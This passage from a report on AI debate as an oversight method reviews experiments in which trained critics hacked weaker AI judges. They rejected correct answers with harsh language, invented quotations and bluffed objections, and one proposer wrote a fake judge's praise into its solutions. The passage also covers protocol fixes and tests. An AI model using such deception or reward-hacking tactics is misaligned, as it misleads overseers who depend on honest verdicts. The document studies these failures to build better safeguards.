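The judge's verdicts got worse even as the answers improved. In the longer debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected correct answers. The Qwen judge also made more false rejections, but the increase was slower and smaller.

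The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, calling it incomplete and well short of a full proof. In the longer debates, it also learned to begin by agreeing that the solution looked correct and then denounce it in the last turn. The initial agreement probably helped because it left the proposer nothing to rebut in its only reply, which came before the attack.

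The proposer may have kept improving because correct answers still survived slightly more often than wrong ones, which can be enough. The experimenters similarly concluded that the proposer still had a reason to offer its best answer even though the judge would probably reject it.

They blamed the critic's behaviour on two features of the rules. The critic gained from every rejection but got no reward for honesty, and it had the last word in both turn orders. They expected the same behaviour with other models and subjects. They thought changing the rules might fix this problem, but that subtler ones could follow.

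The experimenters were also cautious about the improvement in answers. The published curves came from a single random seed (one run of each method), and they had spent more effort refining the debate prompts than the prompts for the proposer without a critic. They had not tested how much each part of the protocol contributed, or whether an untrained critic would have done as well. The debaters' instructions also included a reminder to seek the truth, and they had not measured its effect.

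### Training with a limit on the critic

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, while the judge stayed the same.

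Each side's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes. In the main version, the critic's only statement came last. The judge's instructions were to rule only on the final answer, ignore persuasive language, and remember that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Judge's verdicts during training |
|---|---|---|
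| **AI judge, no critic** | 72.6% | Got steadily worse |
| **AI judge, with critic** | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
| **Correct answers** | 77.3% | No judge |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on an AI judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. But the gain was only 2.1 percentage points, based on three training runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

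More importantly, without a critic, the proposer's accuracy declined after the peak while its reward kept rising. A developer with the correct answers could stop training at the peak, but would not need an AI judge. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, so the stopping point mattered much less.

The proposer trained alone learned to include a fake judge's opinion in its solutions. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 next, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 could come anywhere in the remaining order or could already be finished. The proposer then added imaginary comments from a critic who found no flaws and a judge who praised the logic, and the real judge accepted the answer. Impersonations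 like these appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500.

The proposer that faced a critic didn't develop this habit, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. Its critic often conceded early in training but rarely later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Some of the critic's objections were good. In one minimization problem, the proposer assumed that a quantity could reach a certain boundary value. The critic pointed out that no three positive numbers produce that value, and the judge checked the claim and ruled against the proposer.

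Other objections were bluffs. One proposer correctly solved a geometric sequence problem and checked a special case separately. The critic claimed that this check contradicted the rest of the solution, but the judge worked through the algebra, found no contradiction and accepted the answer. Critics also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these complaints rarely won them a majority of the votes.

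### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting the critic's statements to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing it for going over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. In preliminary runs with no limit, its statements grew much longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

This collapse is an exception to the finding that answers can improve while verdicts get worse. Once the judge rejects nearly everything, the proposer has almost nothing to learn from. The MATH experiment may have shown an early stage of the same collapse. Longer training could have lowered its accuracy too, or the critic's influence might have levelled off.

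Even within the limit, critics used bold type and capitals and insisted that a solution had a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". At 150 words they were more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues now think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the debaters.

To check whether training had settled down, they also tested proposers against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and critics against slightly earlier and later proposers. A steady win rate wasn't enough evidence, because both sides might be improving at the same pace. The proposer seemed to improve until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear sign that the two sides were cycling through the same strategies.

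That is mildly encouraging for the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. But the test compared versions only 5% of training apart, all from the same run, so it couldn't reveal a better strategy that neither version had found.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Training the critic takes time. Kenton and colleagues had to make each update smaller to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch improved the proposer's solutions. An untrained critic would save that time, and in 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, found that it might be enough.

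The group imitated training by choosing the best of many samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, visual and formal proof problems, then 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model judged the results. When the judge saw no critiques, selecting the solutions it rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming problems, which is reward hacking on a small scale. Adding a critic prevented this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones barely changed the accuracy of the selected solutions.

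In preliminary runs at DeepMind, proposers trained against a fixed critic did no better than those trained without one. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

Both results could be right. A proposer that faces the same critic for thousands of debates can learn what that critic misses. The proposer couldn't learn this in the sampling experiment, because selection took place separately for each question and nothing carried over. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method therefore can't find tricks that work on every question. The experiment also had too few questions to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

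### Rebuttals before a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem by itself. They compared a proposer alone, a proposer with a critic, and a proposer that could reply to its critic and so had the last word.

The critic took advantage of the weaker judge. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and emphasized its charges in bold and capitals. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes. The critic easily swayed the judge, despite the judge's instructions to ignore persuasive language.

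When the proposer could reply, it also learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations. The judge's verdicts and the proposer's answers were still more reliable with replies, though a reader would probably have preferred the transcripts without them. When replies were allowed, the proposer trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and no replies.

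One of the published transcripts suggests how a reply can help. The proposer had correctly solved a pair of equations. The critic urged the judge to examine one derivative carefully but named no mistake. The proposer replied that the critic "misrepresents my argument" and that the critique was "baseless". The charge of misrepresentation was exaggerated, since the critic had described the argument fairly accurately. But the reply also restated the derivative and explained why it was correct, and the judge accepted the answer.

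Invented quotations should be even easier to rebut, because the transcript contains the real solution. A judge limited to 50 words may not look for the passage, but the proposer can point to it.

This helps explain why Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference. Their critics had not been trained in a way that rewarded bluffing, so they made fewer false charges that needed correcting. The normal DeepMind judge didn't benefit from rebuttals either, probably because it could already check the mathematics. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and visual problems but reduced it on formal proofs.

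### Debaters with instructions to mislead

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, though one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with normal instructions, both with and without a critic, although the judge was again more robust with a critic.

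The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than inventing a convincing wrong solution. That is encouraging evidence about the reward, but weaker evidence about a model with a lasting aim of its own. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, whereas a model that already aimed to mislead its developers might resist training through exploration hacking. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild and leave learned misbehaviour to later work.

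In some runs with the weakened judge, they also prompted the critic to defend wrong answers and attack correct ones. Training did not stop it from attacking correct answers. It kept inventing arithmetic errors, the judge often accepted these claims, and the verdicts were worse than with an ordinary critic. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as before, so the dishonest critic harmed the verdicts more than the answers, as in the MATH experiment.

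### The difficulty of persuading a judge of the truth

A critic might bluff because it can't tell whether a solution is correct. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training critics on the true answers, with a fixed proposer. They rewarded some critics for correctly labelling each solution as right or wrong, and others for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, which meant supporting correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones.

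The critics became reasonably good at labelling solutions, so the model could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Learning to persuade the judge was much slower. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too erratic to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial verdict.

In ordinary debate training, a critic can raise its reward either by finding and explaining real errors or by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. If explaining the truth takes longer to learn, training may favour the exploits, even if honest criticism would eventually work just as well. This is a serious problem for the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

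### Why the two experiments differed

Kenton and colleagues think the problems in the MATH experiment were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, so its critic had few real mistakes to find. A critic rewarded for rejections has an honest case in only 5 of every 100 debates if 95% of solutions are correct, compared with 30 if 70% are correct, as in the DeepMind experiment.

They also think the easy problems led the MATH experimenters to handicap their model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. A critic that can't work through a solution before responding may have to bluff. Similarly, when Arcadia Alignment turned off Claude's private reasoning, critics often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge good reason to doubt them.

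The judge's strength probably mattered too. The normal DeepMind judge could follow a solution step by step, whereas Llama 3.1 8B was easily swayed by strong language. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, its verdicts got worse and the critic began inventing quotations, which is much closer to what happened in the MATH experiment. But a strong judge is only a partial defence, because false rejections also increased with the Qwen judge.

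The MATH critic could also write several times as much as the DeepMind critic, which overwhelmed its judge too when it had no length limit. Having the last word can't explain the different results by itself, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main version. But the longer MATH debates gave the critic two statements, which it needed to agree first and attack later.

Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Carro and colleagues, who cite both experiments, say that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge is an open challenge.

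### Which forms of decay appeared

The table compares the tactics that trained debaters used with the three patterns of decay.

| Tactic | Experiment | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic says a solution falls short of a full proof** | MATH | Goalpost shift, in the standard |
| **Critic agrees, then condemns the solution in its last turn** | MATH, longer debates | Goalpost shift, in the claim |
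| **Critic disputes the wording of the problem** | DeepMind | Goalpost shift, in the question |
| **Critic invents quotations or says the proposer misread the question** | DeepMind, weakened judge | One side of a mirrored accusation |
| **Proposer replies with capitals and accusations** | DeepMind, weakened judge, with rebuttal | Mirrored accusation, in part |

Goalpost shifts were the most common. The demand for a full proof resembles Bob's demand for a dated photograph of working looms, because a solution can reach the right answer without proving every step. The critic's reversal in the last turn is a cruder shift than a motte-and-bailey argument because the critic doesn't try to hide the contradiction, but it still worked on the Llama judge.

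Mirrored accusations appeared only partly in the DeepMind debates with a rebuttal. Both sides accused each other, but the researchers don't report that they made the same accusations, and the debate ended before the critic could answer. A protocol with more turns would give the debaters more chances to repeat themselves.

Reductio escalation did not appear in either experiment. Calling a flaw catastrophic doesn't count, because it makes the language more extreme without drawing an absurd consequence from the proposer's answer. Questions like these offer few openings for reductio escalation.

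None of this proves that the debaters reached a degenerate equilibrium. In DeepMind's main experiment, the verdicts remained informative, so any equilibrium the debaters reached was not degenerate. In the MATH experiment, the verdicts were becoming less informative, but nobody tested whether either debater could still have gained by changing its strategy.

### What mathematics leaves out

In these experiments, being right was usually an advantage. A judge can check a solution to a mathematics problem by working through it, which is how the DeepMind judge caught the bluff about the geometric sequence. Judges can't check a forecast or a research plan this way, and Kenton and colleagues expect them to find it much harder to separate sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments when there is no objective answer.

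The proposer told to give wrong answers probably returned to correct ones for the same reason. On a disputed question, the easiest way to win might be to say what the judge already believes. Training could then override an instruction to mislead without making the proposer more truthful.

Some tactics that failed in mathematics could also succeed elsewhere. Complaints about ambiguous wording rarely won a majority because competition problems usually have one sensible reading. Questions about whether a policy is fair or an experiment is well designed have several sensible readings, and a critic could choose whichever suited it. A critic could also complain that the proposer has not proved its case, which would be true of almost any forecast.

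Mathematics is harder for debate in one respect, though. The DeepMind judge had to rule on the final answer, and a flawed solution can still end with the right number. Finding a mistake therefore didn't settle the verdict, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem alone. If the judge were assessing the reasoning instead, one well-chosen objection could be enough. The reported accuracy also includes correct answers reached by bad reasoning, so it would be a poor basis for trusting a research plan.

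## Choosing rules that make dishonest tactics costly

The critics in both training experiments bluffed because the rules rewarded bluffing. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) describe the MATH experiment and suggest changes in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They distinguish the prompts and starting weights, which determine how a model behaves at first, from the turn order and the judge's criteria, which determine what earns a reward. They suspect that long training may erase the effect of the prompts. A sentence asking the critic to be honest is therefore probably a weak safeguard, as it was in DeepMind's experiment.

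### Who speaks last

Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that a critic can't save its attack for the last turn, as the critic did in the longer MATH debates.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest sign that speaking last helps a debater. Four models debated moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each of the six possible pairs held 290 debates in which the second speaker could see what the first had just written. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairs.

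Speaking order may not explain all of this. Before each debate, one model chose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it, and it often switched to the side that judge would prefer. The real judge wasn't told to act like the one described, and it picked the same side of a given question about 86% of the time, whoever was arguing. If the model that chose a side also spoke first, many first speakers may have been defending a side that would have lost anyway. These questions also have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether letting one side speak last makes verdicts less accurate. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, judges' accuracy didn't depend significantly on turn order.

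The advantage can also go to the first speaker. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a first-speaker bias when three models work together on a question and speak in a fixed order. Only the first model's opening answer is independent, and the others may follow it. Opponents have no reason to follow each other, so this is weak evidence about adversarial debate.

Simultaneous statements also let the judge read the two sides in either order. With sequential turns, swapping the order would put a reply before the statement it answers. Akbir Khan's team used simultaneous statements in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), as did Carro and colleagues in their 2026 study, which prepared every debate in both orders. Order can affect even good AI judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts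 when the two answers swapped places.

Judging each debate twice doubles the work of reaching a verdict. When both sides give their final statements simultaneously, neither can answer the other's last claims, so the debate needs a rule like the tournament ban on new arguments in the last speech.

### Checking quotations

In DeepMind's debates with a weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution. A simple text search would have exposed them. In the debates about stories hidden from the judge, software marked the genuine quotations. Julian Michael says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this gave the judge "some ground truth".

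No published experiment appears to have compared debates with and without this check. But consultants in the New York University study could also use verified quotations, and judges still accepted many of their wrong answers. Genuine quotations are therefore little protection unless an opponent can produce the passages that the other side leaves out. In the mill debate, Bob's quotation from the newspaper would pass the check even if the next sentence said that only the weaving shed had closed. A designer could let Alice extend any quotation by a few sentences without counting them toward her word limit.

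The check takes little effort when the dispute is about a document. Running a program can serve as the check in a dispute about code, but there may be nothing to check a forecast against.

### Penalties for unfounded objections

Wells and colleagues also suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. They had not yet tested this penalty or the simultaneous final statements.

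A penalty deters invented objections only if it is large enough. Suppose a critic earns one point when the judge rejects an answer and nothing when the critic stays silent. The judge rejects the answer 80% of the time when the critic points out a real flaw and 40% of the time when the flaw is invented. An auditor examines one objection in 20, thoroughly enough to tell whether it was justified. An invented objection then earns an average of 0.4 points minus a twentieth of the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 8 points before silence scores higher.

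Honest critics are often unsure, so too large a penalty will keep them from objecting. With a penalty of 10 points, a critic still gains by objecting if it thinks the flaw has more than about an 11% chance of being real. With a penalty of 40 points, it has to be more than two-thirds sure, so many real flaws would go unmentioned.

It is harder to choose who decides whether an objection was unfounded. The proposer would call every objection unfounded. The judge is a poor choice too, since a bluff that makes the judge reject a correct answer will usually also convince the judge that the objection was fair. The decision has to rely on something the judge lacks, such as an automatic check, an expert with much more time, or questions with known answers mixed in with the rest. Training will then favour bluffs that these checks don't catch. For example, a critic that can recognize the questions with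 known answers may learn to argue honestly only on those.

The designer also has to decide who, if anyone, gets the lost points. If the proposer gets them, it gains by writing correct solutions that look wrong, to tempt the critic into a false objection. If nobody gets them, the game is no longer zero-sum and may have extra equilibria in which the debaters inform the judge poorly.

### Letting the critic agree

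Elasky and colleagues tested critics that could win by agreeing. These critics mostly did not challenge correct answers, but nobody had trained them on this reward.

Training could teach the critic to agree with the proposer whether or not the proposer is right. Suppose the judge accepts every answer that the critic supports, and both debaters win when that happens. If the critic always agrees, both debaters always win, so neither could gain by changing its strategy, and the judge learns nothing from the agreement. This is a degenerate equilibrium even though the debaters never attack each other. It amounts to consultancy with two consultants, because both debaters argue for the same answer.

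Lowering the reward for agreement would help. With the judge from the penalty example, a critic that earned 0.6 points for agreeing would choose agreement over an invented objection, worth 0.4, but would still report a real flaw, worth 0.8. Any reward between 0.4 and 0.8 works. The range shrinks as the judge becomes easier to fool, and it disappears if invented flaws are as convincing as real ones.

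### Several judges

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in a 2026 paper on judge hacking that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues consider it crucial that judges be reliable on the worst claims an adversary can reach as well as on an average claim.

Suppose a judge is wrong about one claim in 100, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 200 claims. The judge has an 87% chance of being wrong about at least one of them. With three equally accurate jurors who make independent mistakes, the chance that a majority is wrong about at least one claim falls to about 6%. If all three share a tenth of their errors, it rises to about 22%.

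*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. For K judges with error rate ε, the variance of the panel's error is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

where r is the correlation between the judges' errors. If r is 0, three judges have a third of the variance of one. If r is 0.7, three judges are worth only 1.25 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 1.43.

Real correlations can be this high or higher. On one benchmark, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated them at 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of copies of a MiniMax model and 0.94 to 0.97 for copies of Qwen3. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge, at three times the cost. None of these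 jurors faced debaters trained to fool a jury. Such debaters would probably learn to look for the errors that jurors share.

The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes that the judge is wrong about some small fraction of questions but that nobody knows which. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may overwrite the judge's answers to up to that fraction of the questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors wherever they fell.

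The fraction is hard to define. Judges may be wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer them towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. A commenter on the post raised the opposite problem, that if the fraction covers all possible questions, Bob may be able to overwrite every answer relevant to the dispute, because those answers are such a tiny part of the whole. Someone suggested in reply raising the fraction until the system stops making progress on its task and then lowering it a little, but acknowledged that this sets the limit by usefulness rather than safety.

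### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the cases so far, the honest debater has known where the other side went wrong. In an obfuscated argument, a claim rests on a chain of subclaims containing a flaw that neither debater can find, even if both know it exists.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. Bob has to guess which range to dispute, with a one in ten chance of being right. If Alice splits his chosen range into ten again, and then once more, his chance of reaching the factor falls to one in 1,000.

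Bob can honestly say only that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic would say the same about a valid proof, so the judge learns nothing from the accusation. If the judge ignores such accusations, Alice can win with any false argument that is complicated enough, but if the judge believes them, Bob can defeat any true argument. In this example Bob could show the judge the quick test, but in most disputes he would have only a well-founded suspicion.

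Rules that work well against bluffing make Bob's position worse. He can't cite the faulty step, so a rule that accusers must cite a passage prevents him from saying that there is one. If he guesses, he will incur the penalty for unfounded objections nine times out of ten.

Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. It arose unplanned in OpenAI's physics debates, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats this as a sign that debaters may tend to drift towards it.

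One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), is to make Alice write out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob goes through the steps until he finds a bad one, and the judge rules on that step alone. For a legal contract drafted by a model, a person would read a few sentences instead of the whole document. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But the method requires a complete argument that is short enough to write out, so it gives up the main attraction of the 2018 proposal, which was that debaters only had to argue a single branch.

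### How prover-estimator debate works

Prover-estimator debate keeps the single branch but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob gives a probability that the claim is true, and Alice earns a small bonus if a random draw based on his probability matches her answer.
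2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A computer uses Bob's probabilities to mark each subclaim true or false at random, and works out whether the original claim would then be true. This settles Alice's bet. If she bet in the right direction, she wins the difference between the result and Bob's earlier probability, and if not, she loses it. Bob's gain or loss is the reverse of hers.
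5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the subject of the next round, with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, the judge rules on the chosen subclaim, and the ruling settles the final bet.

Bob can now express his suspicion without accusing anyone. He loses only if Alice can show which of his probabilities is wrong and in which direction.

In a small example, a claim has four parts and is true only if all four are. The bonus is worth 1 point, and the stakes are 4 points for the bet on Bob's consistency and 16 for the bet on the judge's ruling.

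If Alice's claim is false because of one hidden flaw, Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0%. He says that exactly one of its four parts is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each part has a 75% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice can't profit from the first bet. She then picks a part and bets that 75% is too low. Three times out of four the part is true and she wins a quarter of the stake, or 4 points. Otherwise she loses three-quarters of it, or 12 points. On average she gains nothing, and betting the other way is no better.

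Now suppose the claim is true and Alice knows that every part is true. If Bob still says 0%, he loses no matter what he does next, as the table shows.

| Situation | Bonus | Bet on Bob's consistency | Bet on the judge's ruling | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True claim, and Bob says so** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **True claim, but Bob says 0%, then 100% for each part** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **True claim, but Bob says 0%, then 75% for each part** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
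| **False claim with a hidden flaw, and Bob says 0%, then 75% for each part** | 0 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 on average |

The rising stakes are important because Bob can spread his error over four parts, which makes each estimate only a quarter as wrong. Making the stake four times as large cancels this out.

If Alice planted the flaw herself, she knows which part is false and could win 12 points by betting that Bob's 75% is too high. To counter this, the theory gives Bob somewhat more computing power than Alice and lets him learn from her behaviour. If she tends to pick the false part, he can learn this and lower his estimate for that part. He has to train against each version of Alice before she changes again, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends several updates to Bob for every update to Alice.

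### Stability and the guarantee

The protocol works only for arguments that aren't too sensitive to errors in any one part. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each part changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρ times ε. A proof with twelve necessary steps has a ρ of 12. A claim that most of twelve drug trials found a benefit, when eight did, has a ρ of only 4, because at least two of those eight results would have to be wrong for the claim to be false.

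With stable arguments, the theorem gives two guarantees:

- An honest Alice who knows the answer to every part can secure a minimum average payoff, whatever Bob does.
- Against any Alice, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average payoff to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly.

Alice therefore earns the most by being right. So in every approximate equilibrium of a game in which Bob responds to Alice's strategy, she answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is now a tolerance set in advance.

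The conditions for this are strict. To guarantee that Alice is right more than 95% of the time, ε has to be 1%. With a ρ of 4 and three levels of splitting, Alice's knowledge of the parts and the stability of her argument may then each fail on no more than one question in 25,600, and training has to come similarly close to equilibrium. The bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. Nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct him, because each step requires the correct answers.

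Bob can still defeat an unstable argument that is false, but an honest Alice may lose with one that is true. Buhl and colleagues regard this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because the protocol returns no answer. The loss could be large, since many correct proofs have no stable version and small details can matter a great deal, as when a misplaced comma in a contract costs millions.

The definition of stability has also changed. The original definition caused an error in the 2025 preprint's theorem. Three new co-authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version. Anyone relying on the protocol should use that version.

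### The attempt to train with it

Guan and Hou say that their unsuccessful experiment was the first complete attempt to train language models with this protocol. The debaters argued about long reading passages. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge and voted on the final subclaims.

The training followed the theory in updating the estimator five times for every update to the prover. But it rewarded the estimator for matching the larger models' verdicts on subclaims, whereas in the theory the estimator minimizes the prover's winnings. This change should have made the estimator's task easier, but it also made the game slightly different from the one in the theorem. In tests without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

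Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the equilibrium rewards and what gradient-based training can learn, and say small scale wasn't the only problem. They may be right, but their evidence comes from models that struggled to follow the rules. Nobody appears to have published a run with a stronger model.

### What each rule leaves open

Every rule removes some tactics and leaves others. A designer's list should also include two rules from earlier experiments. Questioning a saved copy of a debater makes it hard for that debater to shift a definition, and word limits stop a critic from winning by sheer length.

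| Rule | Tactic it makes costly | Tactic still available |
|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous final statements** | Agreeing first and attacking last | Making a new claim at the end, which the other side can't answer |
| **Verified quotations** | Inventing evidence | Quoting a true passage out of context |
| **Penalties for unfounded objections** | Accusing without grounds | Objecting too vaguely for anyone to disprove it |
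| **Credit for agreeing** | Attacking correct answers | Approving the proposer's errors |
| **Several judges** | Exploiting one judge's quirks | Exploiting errors that the judges share |
| **Prover-estimator debate** | Hiding a flaw among many subclaims | Steering the last round to a subclaim that the judge gets wrong |

Wells and colleagues worry that a designer who patches one failure after another may be playing "whack-a-mole" with subtler ones. Training makes this likely. Suppose a critic's best bluff wins 40% of the time and its next best wins 38%. A rule that eliminates the best bluff lowers the critic's win rate by 2 percentage points, and after some further training its transcripts will be just as dishonest as before, in a different way. A rule does more good if it lowers the reward for a whole class of bluffs, as a check on quotations does, or raises the reward for honest criticism.

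The rules don't have to eliminate every dishonest tactic, because a tactic does harm only if it scores better than the honest alternative. But the designer has to compare the two under all the rules combined. Penalties and citation rules make honesty the better strategy when a flaw is easy to locate, but otherwise they favor silence. Prover-estimator debate handles hidden flaws, but it leaves out the counterarguments of an ordinary debate, in which Alice might learn that the newspaper notice covered only the weaving shed and explain why that matters.

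## Testing a debate protocol before relying on it

Every rule leaves some dishonest tactic open, so a developer has to find out which tactics work on the judge they plan to use. They can do this using questions that they know the answers to but the judge doesn't. The tests below are ordered roughly from fewest to most resources required, so that a bad protocol fails early.

| Test | What to compare | Stop the project if |
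|---|---|---|
| **1. Remove the exchange** | Verdicts on the same answers with and without the debate | The debate doesn't make verdicts more accurate |
| **2. Swap order and sides** | Verdicts before and after the swap | The share of verdicts that change is more than twice the error rate the developer can accept |
| **3. Accuse correct answers** | Verdicts with an unfounded accusation, a neutral remark and a real objection | Unfounded accusations work nearly as often as real objections |
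| **4. Select what persuades** | Answer accuracy as selection gets stronger | The judge approves more answers while fewer are correct |
| **5. Train briefly** | False rejections and answer accuracy at each checkpoint | Answers get worse, or verdicts do when people will rely on them |

### Choosing the questions

A judge who starts out right can score well by ignoring the debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) therefore recommends testing cases where the judge's first opinion is wrong and checking whether extra time or computation helps in those cases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used questions specialized enough that only about half of the human judges started with the right belief.

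The developer also has to decide what the verdicts are for. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) separates methods for training a model to be honest from methods for catching a false answer while the model is in use. Every false rejection is a failure if people will act on the verdicts, but if the verdicts only supply a training reward, false rejections matter only when they make that reward unreliable.

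### Verdicts with and without the exchange

The judge should rule on each answer with no argument, with the proposer's argument alone, and with the full debate. A developer who skips the no-argument condition may count it as a gain when the debate only corrects mistakes that the proposer's argument caused.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models and found that a plausible explanation made them about 13 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% when the explanation had no real content. Including an empty explanation in the test shows how many verdicts change merely because the prompt looks different.

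The developer should count both the verdicts that debate corrects and those it turns from right to wrong. If it corrects 30 and spoils 15, the net gain of 15 is about 2.2 standard errors (the square root of the 45 changed verdicts is 6.7), so it is probably real. The developer should still read the 15 debates that spoiled a verdict, since they show what misleads this judge. It is also worth checking, as Elasky and colleagues propose, whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge verifies what the critic says.

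### Swapping the order and the sides

Reversing the order is simple when the debaters write simultaneously. When they take turns, a new speaking order changes what each model is responding to, as *When Order Matters* points out, so the developer has to rerun the debate. Side labels can matter too. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) describes separate tests of speaking order and side labels, using 100 real and 100 fake news items.

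Model judges often change their verdicts when the same options are presented in a different order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping two candidates changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), 20 model judges read opposing arguments about legal cases, and reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

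When one side is right and the other wrong, one of two conflicting verdicts must be mistaken. A judge that changes 24% of its verdicts when the order is reversed is therefore wrong at least 12% of the time, averaged over both orders. A developer who needs 90% accuracy can reject any judge that changes more than 20%, without knowing any of the correct answers. Passing this test proves much less, since a judge that is always wrong never changes a verdict.

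Checking whether the judge favours the first speaker overall is not enough. The judge in the legal experiment looked balanced because it picked the first party 51% of the time, but it changed 58% of its verdicts, when tossing a coin would have changed about half.

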